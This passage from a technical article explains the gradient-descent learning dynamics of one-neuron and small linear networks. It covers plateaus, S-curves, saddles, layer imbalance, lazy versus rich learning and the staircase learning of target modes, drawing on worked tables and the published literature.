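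Random starts are practical in high dimensions because the initial flat stage lengthens only logarithmically with dimension. In *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector from the squared sizes of its projections onto known random directions. They showed that the flat stage lasts at most on the order of ln(n) steps for n unknowns, if the number of measurements exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with 100 to 1,000 unknowns, the error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps, while the component along the true vector grew exponentially. The error then shrank by a constant factor per step, reaching five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

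A nonlinear network in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) behaves much the same way. ReLU neurons output zero when their total input is negative. With a small start, the two neurons first approach a saddle and must break a symmetry to leave it. The analysis predicts that the escape time rises with ln(d) at a slope of ½. In simulations, the escape time did rise roughly linearly in ln(d), while the time from the escape to the global minimum hardly changed with d. The slope is ½ for the same reason as in the linear model. Escape depends on an initial difference about the size of a single coordinate, whose square is of order 1/d.

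### Large starts: a fall, a plateau and a drop

If the neuron starts with a large perpendicular component, its output is large and wrong, and the loss begins above its value at the origin. Take λ = 1, a₀ = 0.01 and b₀ = 2:

| t | a² | b² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 4.000 | 4.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.444 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.235 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.160 | 0.256 |
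| 4 | 0.009 | 0.120 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.093 | 0.230 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.061 | 0.149 |
| 7 | 0.678 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.932 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The loss first falls as the neuron shrinks towards the origin. Up to t = 0.375, while ‖v‖² is greater than λ, the component along the target shrinks as well. The loss then stays near 0.25, its value at the origin, until the target component is large enough to lower it noticeably. It then drops along much the same S-curve as before, but later. The neuron reaches half strength at t = 6.6, compared with t = 4.6 for a neuron with the same a₀ and no perpendicular component. The delay comes from the term 2λb₀²T, since the leftover output slows the growth of every component.

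Most convergence proofs avoid such starts. *Gradient descent in matrix factorization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier result for networks of any width that requires an initial scale of order d^(−3κ²), where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the gap to the next relevant one. For a one-mode target in 100 dimensions, κ is 1 and the scale is about one millionth. The paper instead studies starts whose size does not shrink with d. For a single neuron, it reviews an argument from work on phase retrieval that tracks the ratio of the perpendicular part to the part along the strongest eigenvector. If the step size η is small enough and the gap between the top two eigenvalues is Δ, each step multiplies this ratio by at most 1 − ηΔ/3. Under gradient flow, the ratio after time t is at most exp(−Δt) times its initial value, so the rate proved for finite steps is about a third of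 the rate for gradient flow.

### "Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves"

In 2022 Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris published an informal explanation of these curves, "Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves", on the forum LessWrong. They observed that some tasks depend on a single component, such as one number or one vector, and that gradient descent learns these exponentially fast with no plateau. On other tasks, a model does well only if several components are near their targets at once. Each component then gets a weak gradient until the others improve, so progress is slow at first and speeds up as the components improve.

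Their simplest example fitted a rank-one target with the product of two separate vectors, which is the one-neuron network with untied layers. For random high-dimensional vectors, they described the initial guess decaying exponentially at first. The loss then plateaued while the correct component was still small, fell rapidly, and levelled off. Their simulations and the table above both follow this pattern.

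In the exact solution, the early decay is algebraic when the two vectors have the same length and the target component is still negligible. The squared length b² then follows b₀²/(1 + 2b₀²t). Jermyn and Shlegeris called this decay exponential because each vector shrinks exponentially if the other stays the same size, but both vectors shrink. In the example with b₀ = 2, b² halves from 4 to 2 in 0.125 units of time, and the next three halvings take 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Exponential decay at the initial rate would leave b² at about 0.001 by t = 1, whereas the true value is 0.444. The long tail slows the growth of the correct component during the plateau.

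In networks with more neurons than the target has modes, the error falls exponentially late in training if the layers are separate and differ in size. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023) proved this in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, with a rate that depends on the initialisation scale. They also showed that if the layers are tied, the surplus directions decay so slowly that the squared error falls no faster than 1/t². A single neuron fitting a single mode has no surplus direction, so its algebraic phase ends once exp(2λt) dominates D(t).

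Jermyn and Shlegeris also varied the rank of the target and the model together, using 100-dimensional vectors. At rank 10, the curve looked similar to the one at rank 1 but had a longer plateau. At rank 100 (full rank), the plateau disappeared and the early decay led directly into a power law. They reasoned that a larger set of random vectors covers more of the space the target occupies, so every component gets a useful gradient from the beginning. They also suggested that learning different vectors at different rates makes the transition more gradual. They concluded that lower rank means a longer plateau, which holds between ranks 10 and 100, but the plateau was shorter at rank 1 than at rank 10.

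The last example was a simplified attention head, a product of four low-rank matrices without the softmax step that normalises attention weights in a real model. At rank 2, its loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. Its early gradient can have the wrong sign until enough of the matrices align, which cannot happen with a single tied neuron.

Readers asked in the comments how far the pattern depends on the training method, and several quick experiments followed:

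- Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, lengthened the early decay in runs with ten random seeds.
- Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, left most of the behaviour unchanged but brought the plateau back at rank 100, in every run that Jermyn tried. A commenter's rank-one runs with AdamW, a variant with weight decay, mainly went faster.
- Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, produced two plateaus at rank 2. At rank 10 Jermyn had trouble reaching zero loss, and at rank 100 the curve looked the same as with squared error.

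Some runs also showed a temporary bump in how well the learned vectors matched the target. Jermyn guessed that two vectors were growing towards the same target vector until one had to change direction, and noted that the bumps appeared only above rank 1. Another commenter warned against drawing strong conclusions from single runs. These experiments are suggestive at best, and the one-neuron formulas don't cover Adam or cross-entropy.

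The post ended by asking whether any S-curves arise without multiple components. Fitting v² to 1 is a borderline case, since it has only one weight but multiplies that weight by itself. So an S-curve in the exact model requires a growth rate proportional to the current size, and the number of separate parameters matters less. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda later included the post in a list of open problems, *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*. Nanda proposed looking for the same mechanism in more complex models, beginning with a small attention-only network trained on repeated random text, and building toy models closer to a real transformer.

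### A pause at the weaker mode

So far the target has had one mode, and the only plateau before the end has been near the origin. The neuron that paused at a saddle in the earlier example (eigenvalues 2 and 1, starting from c₁ = 0.000001 and c₂ = 0.01) produces a second one:

| t | Strength of mode 1 | Strength of mode 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.250 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.230 | 1.148 |
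| 5 | 0.000 | 0.688 | 1.024 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 0.085 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| 9 | 0.494 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| 10 | 1.416 | 0.292 | 0.417 |
| 12 | 1.985 | 0.007 | 0.254 |

The loss falls from 1.25 to a plateau near 1.00, where it stays within 0.01 from about t = 5.3 to t = 7.3, and then drops towards 0.25. The first fall has the same timing as in the one-mode example, because the first mode is too weak to interfere. The two components are equal at t ≈ 9.2, and in general this switch comes at

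t = ln(c₂(0)/c₁(0)) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

for positive components.

The second plateau appears only if the second mode is nearly learned before the switch. For these eigenvalues, this requires c₁(0) to be well below c₂(0)². Scaling down both initial components therefore removes the plateau. If both are ten thousand times smaller, the switch still comes at t = 9.2, but the neuron is still tiny. When the first mode reaches half strength, near t = 11.7, c₁ is already about twelve times c₂, and the loss shows a single drop. In networks with many neurons, by contrast, smaller initial weights make the steps in the loss more distinct.

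In two dimensions, only about one random direction in 16,000 has a ratio c₁/c₂ of 0.0001 or less. Narrow gaps between eigenvalues make slow runs much more common. In *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) simulated the same one-neuron loss in 50 dimensions, with top eigenvalues 1 and 1 − δ and 2,000 random starts of length one for each gap δ. After 1,000 units of time, gradient flow had reached a point without downward curvature in every run for δ = 0.1, in 88% of runs for δ = 0.005, and in 53% for both δ = 0.002 and δ = 0.001. Their method, which adds a penalty for negative curvature to the loss, succeeded in every run, though each step takes far more computation in high dimensions.

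Mudrik and colleagues describe the failed runs as trapped near saddles. At the smallest gap, δ = 0.001, many of these neurons were probably still turning slowly between the two eigenvectors, because the ratio formula gives c₁/c₂ growth of only a factor of 2.7 in 1,000 units of time. Stopping there adds little to the loss, since even the saddle is only ¼(λ₁² − λ₂²) above the minimum, or about 0.0005 for this gap. A long pause at a high loss, like the one in the table, requires well-separated eigenvalues and an initial c₁ much smaller than c₂.

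### The error that remains

In the two-mode example, the loss settles at ¼λ₂² = 0.25, where λ₂ is the strength of the missing mode. With more modes, it settles at ¼(λ₂² + λ₃² + …), so the ratio L/L(origin) no longer tends to zero.

Learning the second mode lowered the loss by ¼λ₂² = 0.25, and replacing it with the first lowered the loss by a further ¼(λ₁² − λ₂²) = 0.75. As the network approaches the lowest loss a single neuron can reach, the excess above that minimum is approximately ½(λ₁ − λ₂)c₂², which decays at rate 2(λ₁ − λ₂). More training removes this excess, but lowering the minimum itself would require a second neuron.

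## Separate input and output weights

The rank-one model ties its two layers together, but an ordinary network trains them separately. The smallest such network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Let x be the input weight, y the output weight and λ > 0 the target. (The training data no longer appear, so these letters are free.) The loss is ½(λ − xy)², and gradient flow gives

dx/dt = (λ − xy)y,  dy/dt = (λ − xy)x

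### The conserved difference

As noted earlier, gradient flow changes x² and y² at the same rate, so the imbalance

δ = x² − y²

keeps its starting value. Each path therefore lies on a hyperbola in the (x, y) plane. Saxe and colleagues trace this law to a symmetry of the loss: multiplying x by a constant and dividing y by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

The minima form another hyperbola, xy = λ, and the weights move along the first hyperbola until they reach this one. Since x² + y² is at least |δ|, the path stays at least √|δ| from the saddle at the origin, which shortens the plateau.

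The law is exact only for gradient flow. Finite steps change δ slightly, and noise can change it a lot. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) reports that noise in the training labels gradually shrinks the first layer and moves the network from lazy to rich learning.

### An equation for the output alone

Let p = xy be the output weight times the input weight, which is all that the loss depends on. The product rule gives dp/dt = (x² + y²)(λ − p). Because (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4x²y², we can eliminate the weights:

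dp/dt = √(δ² + 4p²) · (λ − p)

If δ = 0 and p is positive, the square root is 2p, and the equation is the logistic equation from the symmetric model. If |δ| is much larger than 2λ, the square root stays close to |δ| while p is between 0 and λ. The error λ − p then decays like exp(−|δ|t), with no plateau.

The equation also has an exact solution between these limits. With κ = √(δ² + 4λ²), the ratio

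(δ² + 4λp + κ√(δ² + 4p²)) / (λ − p)

grows exactly as exp(κt). For δ = 0 and positive p it reduces to a multiple of p/(λ − p), which grows as exp(2λt), as before. Saxe and colleagues integrated the same equation in an appendix using hyperbolic coordinates, though their printed formulas lose a factor of two.

Here is p(t) for λ = 1 and a starting output of 0.0001:

| t | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 10 |
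|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.633 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.057 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.159 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.590 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first column shows rich learning, with both weights growing a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. The last column shows lazy learning. The input weight only grows from 3.162 to 3.178, while the output weight rises from almost zero to 0.315. In the middle column, learning starts out lazy, with p growing at a steady rate of about 0.1, and speeds up once 2p exceeds δ, near t = 0.5.

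Researchers often define the two regimes through the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a gradient step on one training input changes the output for another. In this network the kernel is proportional to x² + y² = √(δ² + 4p²). When |δ| is large, the kernel is nearly constant and the network learns like linear regression with a fixed step size. When δ is zero, the kernel grows with the output. People often associate lazy learning with large initial weights. In a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, large weights can give a small output only if they are imbalanced, because |δ| must be large when x² + y² is large and p is small.

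*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* uses the same identity to bound the loss. The loss falls at a relative rate of 2√(δ² + 4p²), which is never less than 2|δ|. Even a balanced start has a guaranteed rate, 4(λ − |λ − p(0)|), if its initial output p(0) is closer to λ than zero is. This rate is only 0.0004 for the balanced column of the table, because the bound must also hold during the plateau.

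### Starts of the wrong sign

In the tied model the output is a square and can't be negative. With separate weights, x and y can start with opposite signs, and the output then has to pass through zero to reach a positive target. Adding and subtracting the two flow equations gives

d(x + y)/dt = (λ − p)(x + y),  d(x − y)/dt = −(λ − p)(x − y)

While p is below λ, the sum x + y grows in magnitude and the difference shrinks, and their product is always δ. If x + y is zero at the start, it stays zero, and the output −x² rises towards zero as the weights converge to the saddle. From any other starting point, the output converges to λ and both weights end up with the same sign as x + y.

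The sum also sets the length of the plateau. From a small start, the output reaches λ/2 after approximately

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(2√λ / |x(0) + y(0)|)

For λ = 1, the wait is 2.3 when the weights start at x = 0.1 and y = 0.09. It rises to 5.3 when y starts at −0.09 instead, because the two weights nearly cancel when added.

De Oliveira, Siami and Sontag (2023) prove in *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow* that, with one input and one output, the same description is exact for any number of hidden neurons. If the target is positive, training leads to the saddle exactly when every neuron's input weight starts as the negative of its output weight. If the target is negative, this happens exactly when the two weights start equal in every neuron.

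Ordinary training can put a network on this set. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) consider reversal learning, in which a network that has learned one target must then learn its negative. A balanced network finishes the first task with x = y = √λ, and training it on the target −λ then leads to the saddle. In simulations, numerical errors push the network off the saddle, but only after a very long delay. In theory, any nonzero imbalance keeps the network from getting stuck there. For λ = 1, the exact solution takes 3.3 units of time to go from an output of 1 to −½ when δ = 0.1, and 7.9 when δ = 0.001. The delay grows only logarithmically as the imbalance shrinks.

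### One neuron, many inputs and outputs

Now let the neuron have a vector v of input weights and a vector u of output weights, with a target matrix M. The flow is

dv/dt = Mᵀu − ‖u‖²v,  du/dt = Mv − ‖v‖²u

The conserved imbalance is δ = ‖v‖² − ‖u‖². We can therefore write ‖u‖² as half of ‖v‖² + ‖u‖² − δ, and ‖v‖² as half of ‖v‖² + ‖u‖² + δ. Substituting these and stacking the weights into one vector w = (v, u)/√2 gives

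dw/dt = Fw − ‖w‖²w

where F is the symmetric matrix with blocks (δ/2)I and Mᵀ in its top row and M and −(δ/2)I in its bottom row. This is the flow of the tied neuron with F in place of the target, so the closed form derived for that model also solves this one. Dominé and colleagues use the corresponding matrix equation for wider networks, provided that the conserved difference is a multiple of the identity matrix. With one hidden neuron the difference is a single number, so this condition always holds.

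Each mode of M with singular value s gives F a pair of eigenvalues, ±√(s² + δ²/4). Input directions that don't affect the target contribute δ/2, and output directions along which the target has no component contribute −δ/2. The neuron turns towards the top eigenvector, which belongs to the strongest mode, at a speed set by the gap between the top two eigenvalues. For singular values 2 and 1, the gap is 1 if the layers are balanced, but only 0.29 if |δ| = 10. Imbalance therefore makes the weights grow faster but slows the neuron's alignment with the strongest mode.

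Even a target with a single output can expose this slowness. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve this case exactly for any imbalance, and also for layers with different learning rates. The target is then a vector β. Let φ be the cosine of the angle between v and β, and let μ be the output weight times the length of v. For equal learning rates their equations are

dμ/dt = √(δ² + 4μ²) · (φ‖β‖ − μ)

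dφ/dt = 2μ‖β‖(1 − φ²) / (√(δ² + 4μ²) + δ)

The first equation is the scalar one again, except that the target is now only the part of β that lies along the neuron's current direction. The sign of δ didn't matter for a single input, but it matters here:

- If the output weight is much larger (δ strongly negative), v turns almost at once and μ approaches its target exponentially. This is lazy learning.
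- If the input weights are much larger (δ strongly positive), μ quickly reaches φ‖β‖, the best fit available without turning. The neuron then turns slowly, at a rate of about ‖β‖²/δ. Kunin and colleagues call this *delayed rich* learning.

Suppose that β has length one, the output starts close to zero, φ starts at 0.1 and |δ| = 10. If the output weight is larger, the error falls below 1% in about half a unit of time. If the input weights are larger, the loss drops only from 0.5 to 0.495 in that time, and φ takes about 30 units to reach 0.9. The second loss curve therefore has a long plateau, which someone might well attribute to a small initialisation even though the input weights are large.

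The exact saddle-bound set for a vector neuron also follows from F. If the strongest mode has singular value s₁, input singular vector a and output singular vector b, the neuron misses the global minimum when its starting weights satisfy

s₁(aᵀv) + (√(s₁² + δ²/4) − δ/2)(bᵀu) = 0

This means the start has no component along F's top eigenvector. For one output, the condition matches the boundary that Kunin and colleagues found between the neuron's two basins of attraction. If δ = 0, it becomes aᵀv + bᵀu = 0. Random weights satisfy the condition with probability zero. So if the top singular value is strictly larger than the rest, a neuron with random initial weights reaches the best rank-one fit whatever its imbalance.

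### Convergence with a one-neuron layer

Two papers prove convergence for linear networks of any depth in which at least one layer has a single neuron. That layer can be the output layer, and the other layers can be wide. Both papers assume white data and balanced weights.

Most earlier proofs applied in the lazy regime. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (Eftekhari, 2020) gives a guarantee outside it, for targets whose strongest singular value s₁ exceeds the second, s₂. It proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every balanced start that is sufficiently far from zero and sufficiently well aligned with the strongest mode. The alignment is sufficient when the product of the input-side and output-side cosines exceeds s₂/s₁. A second theorem gives an exponential rate if s₂/s₁ is small enough.

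These conditions exclude most small random starts. If s₂/s₁ is ½, the product of cosines must exceed ½, but it is typically around 0.01 for random vectors in 100 dimensions. Eftekhari presents the result as theory, not as advice on how to initialise a network, and leaves layers with more than one neuron as an open problem.

*Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* covers every balanced start with a nonzero output, for targets whose nonzero singular values all differ. The network's product has one left and one right singular vector, which can be projected onto the corresponding singular vectors of each target mode. Gradient flow learns the strongest mode for which the two projections have a nonzero sum. If the sum is zero for every mode, the output goes to zero. For two layers, this is the balanced case of the condition above, extended to the weaker modes.

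The proof also divides training into stages. If the initialization has the wrong sign for the strongest mode, the first stage corrects it, which takes longer the closer the sum is to zero. The output may shrink during this stage and the next. It grows again only in the last stage, where convergence is exponential.

The paper tests the theorem on six-layer networks, with initial weights chosen to lead to particular saddles. Gradient descent stalled at the predicted saddles, but after a long time it could escape and reach a global minimum. The paper suggests that rounding errors and the small imbalance created by finite steps caused the escape. In practice, membership in the saddle-bound set therefore predicts long delays better than final outcomes.

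### From one neuron to matrices

With h hidden neurons, the conserved quantity is the h-by-h matrix

VᵀV − UᵀU

The proof is the same as for scalars, since gradient flow changes VᵀV and UᵀU at the same rate and so keeps their difference constant. The diagonal entries of this difference are the imbalances of the individual neurons. Each off-diagonal entry compares the dot product of two neurons' input weights with the dot product of their output weights.

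This law alone doesn't give the path. Saxe and colleagues obtain it by choosing *aligned* starting weights, which means that the input and output weights for each mode of the target point along the same direction in the space of hidden neurons. The directions for different modes are perpendicular, so the modes never interact, and each one follows the scalar equations for x and y. If the two layers also start at equal sizes, each mode follows a logistic curve that depends on that mode's singular value.

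A random network satisfies neither condition, so Saxe and colleagues tested the formula in simulations. They used 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree, and trained a network with 32 hidden neurons from small random weights. The strengths of the modes followed the predicted curves fairly closely but with a delay, because initially overlapping modes had to separate first. Fukumizu's earlier solution requires balanced layers but not aligned ones.

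In *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models* (2021), Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues analysed the flow without assuming small, balanced or aligned weights. They found that the speed of convergence depends on the singular values of the data and the size of the conserved matrix. This doesn't give a simple formula for every starting point. According to a table in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, which Tarmoun co-wrote, the 2021 convergence results cover aligned weights with any imbalance, and unaligned weights if the imbalance is homogeneous. Dominé and colleagues describe the 2021 solutions as numerically unstable and hard to interpret.

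Dominé and colleagues give explicit formulas for the learning dynamics from the lazy to the rich regime. They assume white inputs, a conserved difference equal to a multiple of the identity, and as many hidden neurons as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. The weights don't have to be aligned, but if they are, each mode's curve becomes logistic as the imbalance goes to zero and exponential as it goes to infinity, as for a single neuron.

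The formulas also describe the weights, which can't be determined from the loss curve alone. With a large imbalance, the layer with large weights barely changes and carries little information about the task. The layer with small weights still aligns with the task, even though the network as a whole counts as lazy. When the network has equally many inputs and outputs, balanced solutions are the least sensitive to noise in the weights. In the scalar model, this is because x² + y² ends at √(δ² + 4λ²), which is smallest when δ = 0.

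The link between imbalance and laziness is specific to linear networks. In ReLU networks, Kunin and colleagues found that larger output weights can speed up rich learning, because small changes to the input weights change which inputs activate each neuron.

### Lazy in some modes and rich in others

Wide networks with random weights usually have layers of similar size, so one might expect them to behave like the balanced model. But they often learn lazily. To see why, take one input, one output and h hidden neurons, so that x and y are vectors of length h and the output is p = xᵀy. The equation for p keeps its form, with |δ| replaced by

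‖x + y‖ · ‖x − y‖

This product is also constant during training. If the weights are independent with variance σ², x and y both have squared length close to σ²h and are almost perpendicular, so the product is about 2σ²h even though neither layer is larger than the other. In a single neuron, x and y are numbers, so they can't be perpendicular.

Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, show that something similar holds approximately for matrices if the network is much wider than its input and output. In our notation, a mode that is aligned with the target and has singular value λ follows

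dp/dt ≈ 2√(p² + σ⁴h²) · (λ − p)

A mode is lazy while its strength p is below σ²h and rich once p is above it, so one network can be lazy in its weak modes and rich in its strong ones at the same time. All modes start lazy, and those with large enough targets cross the threshold and speed up.

Tu and colleagues tested this on a noisy matrix whose true signal had rank 5. The five largest singular values accelerated as they crossed the threshold and converged before the rest, which mostly fitted noise. The test error was lowest in the short interval after the first five converged and before the rest did. For d-by-d matrices, Tu and colleagues let σ²h grow as a power of d. If the exponent is below one, the strong modes enter the rich regime and the network can recover the signal. If it is above one, every mode stays in the lazy regime, and the network fits signal and noise at the same rate.

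The lazy phase also lets modes that start with the wrong sign recover. In a perfectly balanced network whose modes are aligned but have random signs, each mode has an even chance of starting negative, and the negative ones get stuck at zero. When σ²h is positive, the factor in front of λ − p never vanishes, so a mode with the wrong sign passes through zero and continues to its target.

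## Several neurons and a target of higher rank

One neuron can hold only one mode, so a target with several modes needs several neurons. Take tied layers again, now with r neurons whose weight vectors are the columns of a matrix U. The output is W = UUᵀ, and the flow is

dU/dt = (M − W)U

All the neurons follow this equation with the same error matrix M − W, so they affect each other only through W. The product rule turns it into an equation for W alone:

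dW/dt = WM + MW − 2W²

The path of the output therefore depends only on W(0), not on how it is split among the neurons. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) pointed this out for a wider class of losses in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, which matters when part of the target is missing.

### Solving the matrix equation

The equation for W is the Riccati equation mentioned earlier. If W is invertible, its inverse P obeys a linear equation:

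dP/dt = 2I − MP − PM

For a single neuron, the inverse strength 1/c₁² played the same role. The solution is

P(t) = exp(−Mt) (P(0) + G(t)) exp(−Mt),  G(t) = 2∫₀ᵗ exp(2Ms) ds

G has the same eigenvectors as M. Its eigenvalues are (exp(2λᵢt) − 1)/λᵢ, or 2t for a mode with eigenvalue zero. Inverting P gives W, and a small rearrangement removes the inverse of the starting matrix:

W(t) = exp(Mt) W(0) (I + G(t)W(0))⁻¹ exp(Mt)

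This form, from *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, also works when W(0) is not invertible, which always happens when there are fewer neurons than inputs.

### One S-curve per mode

Suppose W(0) has the same eigenvectors as M. The simplest such initialisation is U(0) = √α·I, which gives W(0) = αI. Here α is the initial scale of the output W, so the weights have size √α. For example, α = 10⁻⁸ corresponds to weights of size 10⁻⁴.

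With an aligned start, W keeps the eigenvectors of M throughout training, so the matrix equation splits into one equation per mode. Each is the logistic equation of a single neuron fitting a one-mode target, and the strength sᵢ of mode i reaches half its final value at

Tᵢ ≈ (1/(2λᵢ)) ln(λᵢ/α)

For small α, this is close to (1/(2λᵢ)) ln(1/α). Shrinking the initial weights therefore delays the weaker modes more than the stronger ones. The individual curves move apart without stretching, so the loss curve becomes a staircase.

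The loss is the sum of the separate errors, L = ¼Σ(λᵢ − sᵢ)². Once the network has learned the first k modes and the rest are still near zero, the loss sits at

¼(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

For eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, with α = 10⁻⁸, the predicted plateaus are at 5.25, 1.25 and 0.25, and the half-strength times are 2.48, 4.78 and 9.21.

| t | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 5.250 |
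| 2 | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 5.078 |
| 2.5 | 2.192 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.067 |
| 3 | 3.941 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.249 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 0.085 | 0.000 | 1.167 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 1.416 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| 6 | 4.000 | 1.985 | 0.002 | 0.249 |
| 7 | 4.000 | 2.000 | 0.012 | 0.244 |
| 8 | 4.000 | 2.000 | 0.082 | 0.211 |
| 9 | 4.000 | 2.000 | 0.396 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 4.000 | 2.000 | 0.829 | 0.007 |

A network with several neurons keeps each mode it has learned as it learns the next, whereas the single neuron that paused at a weaker mode had to unlearn that mode to learn the stronger one.

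The staircase disappears if α is too large. With the same eigenvalues and α = 0.01, the half-strength times are 0.75, 1.32 and 2.30, and the second mode starts to rise before the first has finished. The loss is 0.89 at t = 1, 0.28 at t = 1.5 and 0.11 at t = 2, so it passes the two lower plateau heights without levelling off.

Close eigenvalues have the same effect. With eigenvalues 2.2, 2 and 1.8 and α = 10⁻⁸, the modes reach half strength at times 4.37, 4.78 and 5.28. Each takes about one unit of time to grow from 10% to 90%, so the three curves overlap and the loss shows one drop. For each mode to reach 90% before the next reaches 10%, α would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻²¹. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the modes rise in strict order, and we should expect a smooth curve when there are very many closely spaced modes.

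### How small the start must be

*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* makes this precise. Let Mₖ be the best rank-k approximation of M, which keeps only the k strongest modes. Its theorem states how small α must be for W to come within a chosen error ε of each Mₖ in turn, and when W gets that close. The error is the largest singular value of W − Mₖ.

For an aligned start, write the starting strength of mode i as αaᵢ. The theorem uses two constants,

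c = ε / (largest aᵢ),  C = λ₁² / (ε · smallest aᵢ)

where the smallest aᵢ is taken over the modes with nonzero eigenvalues. These eigenvalues must all differ, and ε must be no larger than the smallest of them. If α ≤ c and

ln(c/α) / ln(C/α) > λₖ₊₁/λₖ

for each pair of neighbouring nonzero eigenvalues, then W is within ε of Mₖ throughout the window

ln(C/α)/(2λₖ) ≤ t ≤ ln(c/α)/(2λₖ₊₁)

The window begins when mode k has come within ε of its target and ends before mode k + 1 exceeds ε, except for the last window, which never ends.

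Let ε = 0.1 in the example with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1. The condition then holds for α below 6 × 10⁻⁵. At α = 10⁻⁸, the output is within 0.1 of the best rank-one fit from t = 2.94 to 4.03, of the best rank-two fit from 5.87 to 8.06, and of the full target from 11.75 onwards. Stopping training between t = 5.87 and 8.06 therefore gives a rank-two approximation without limiting the number of neurons. For eigenvalues 2.2, 2 and 1.8, the same accuracy requires α below about 10⁻²⁸. No practical initialisation is that small, so early stopping is a poor way to separate modes of nearly equal strength.

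A second theorem covers starts that are not aligned. Write W(0) = αA, where A is invertible, and let B be the larger of the top eigenvalues of A and A⁻¹. The windows have the same form, but now

c = ε/(16B²),  C = 16λ₁²B²/ε

and α must also be at most c/B. In the example, the bound on α becomes about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for B = 1 and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for B = 10. For a square matrix of independent Gaussian weights, B is typically of the order of the number of inputs, so the guarantee soon demands tiny weights. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and the constants are probably pessimistic. The proof also requires at least as many neurons as inputs, and the paper leaves narrower networks and separate layers to future work.

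### How neurons share modes and compete for them

Random initial weights are never exactly aligned. To see what changes, collect the components of all r neurons along qᵢ into one vector, aᵢ = Uᵀqᵢ. Its squared length is the strength of mode i. With a single neuron, aᵢ was just the number cᵢ. The flow becomes

daᵢ/dt = λᵢaᵢ − Σⱼ (aⱼ·aᵢ)aⱼ

where the dot denotes the scalar product. Two modes interact only if their vectors overlap in the space of neurons. Aligned starts avoid this by making the vectors perpendicular.

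When the vectors start small and unaligned, they at first grow independently, each at its own rate λᵢ. Once the network has learned the first mode, a₁ has squared length λ₁. The part of a₂ parallel to a₁ then changes at rate λ₂ − λ₁, which is negative, so it shrinks. The part perpendicular to a₁ keeps growing at rate λ₂. The second mode therefore grows only from the part of its initial weight that does not overlap with the first.

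The same happens at each later step. In the limit of small α, the closed form shows that mode k grows as if it had started with only the part of aₖ(0) perpendicular to the vectors of all the stronger modes. If this part makes up a fraction f of the squared length, the delay is

ln(1/f)/(2λₖ)

In the three-mode example, if a₂(0) makes an angle of only about 6 degrees with a₁(0), then f is about 0.01, and the second mode reaches half strength at t ≈ 5.9 instead of 4.8. For random weights, f averages (r − k + 1)/r. With 100 neurons, the first few modes barely affect each other, but a hundredth mode would on average have only one hundredth of its initial weight left to grow from.

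This also explains the limit on the number of modes. A single neuron gives only one direction in neuron space, so after the first mode no perpendicular direction is left for a second. A network with r neurons has r perpendicular directions, enough for r modes.

At the end of training, the vectors aᵢ of the learned modes are perpendicular, but they need not lie along the axes of individual neurons, and each neuron usually carries a mixture of modes. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) describe the underlying symmetry in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the network's output unchanged, and the weights then follow the same path through training with the same rotation applied. Gradient descent therefore does not favor solutions in which each mode has its own neuron.

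On the first plateau after the origin, every neuron points along q₁ or −q₁, and the squared lengths of the neurons add up to λ₁. A network with a thousand neurons then computes the same function as a single neuron of length √λ₁, and a rotation turns it into one neuron of that length and 999 of length zero.

### From saddle to saddle

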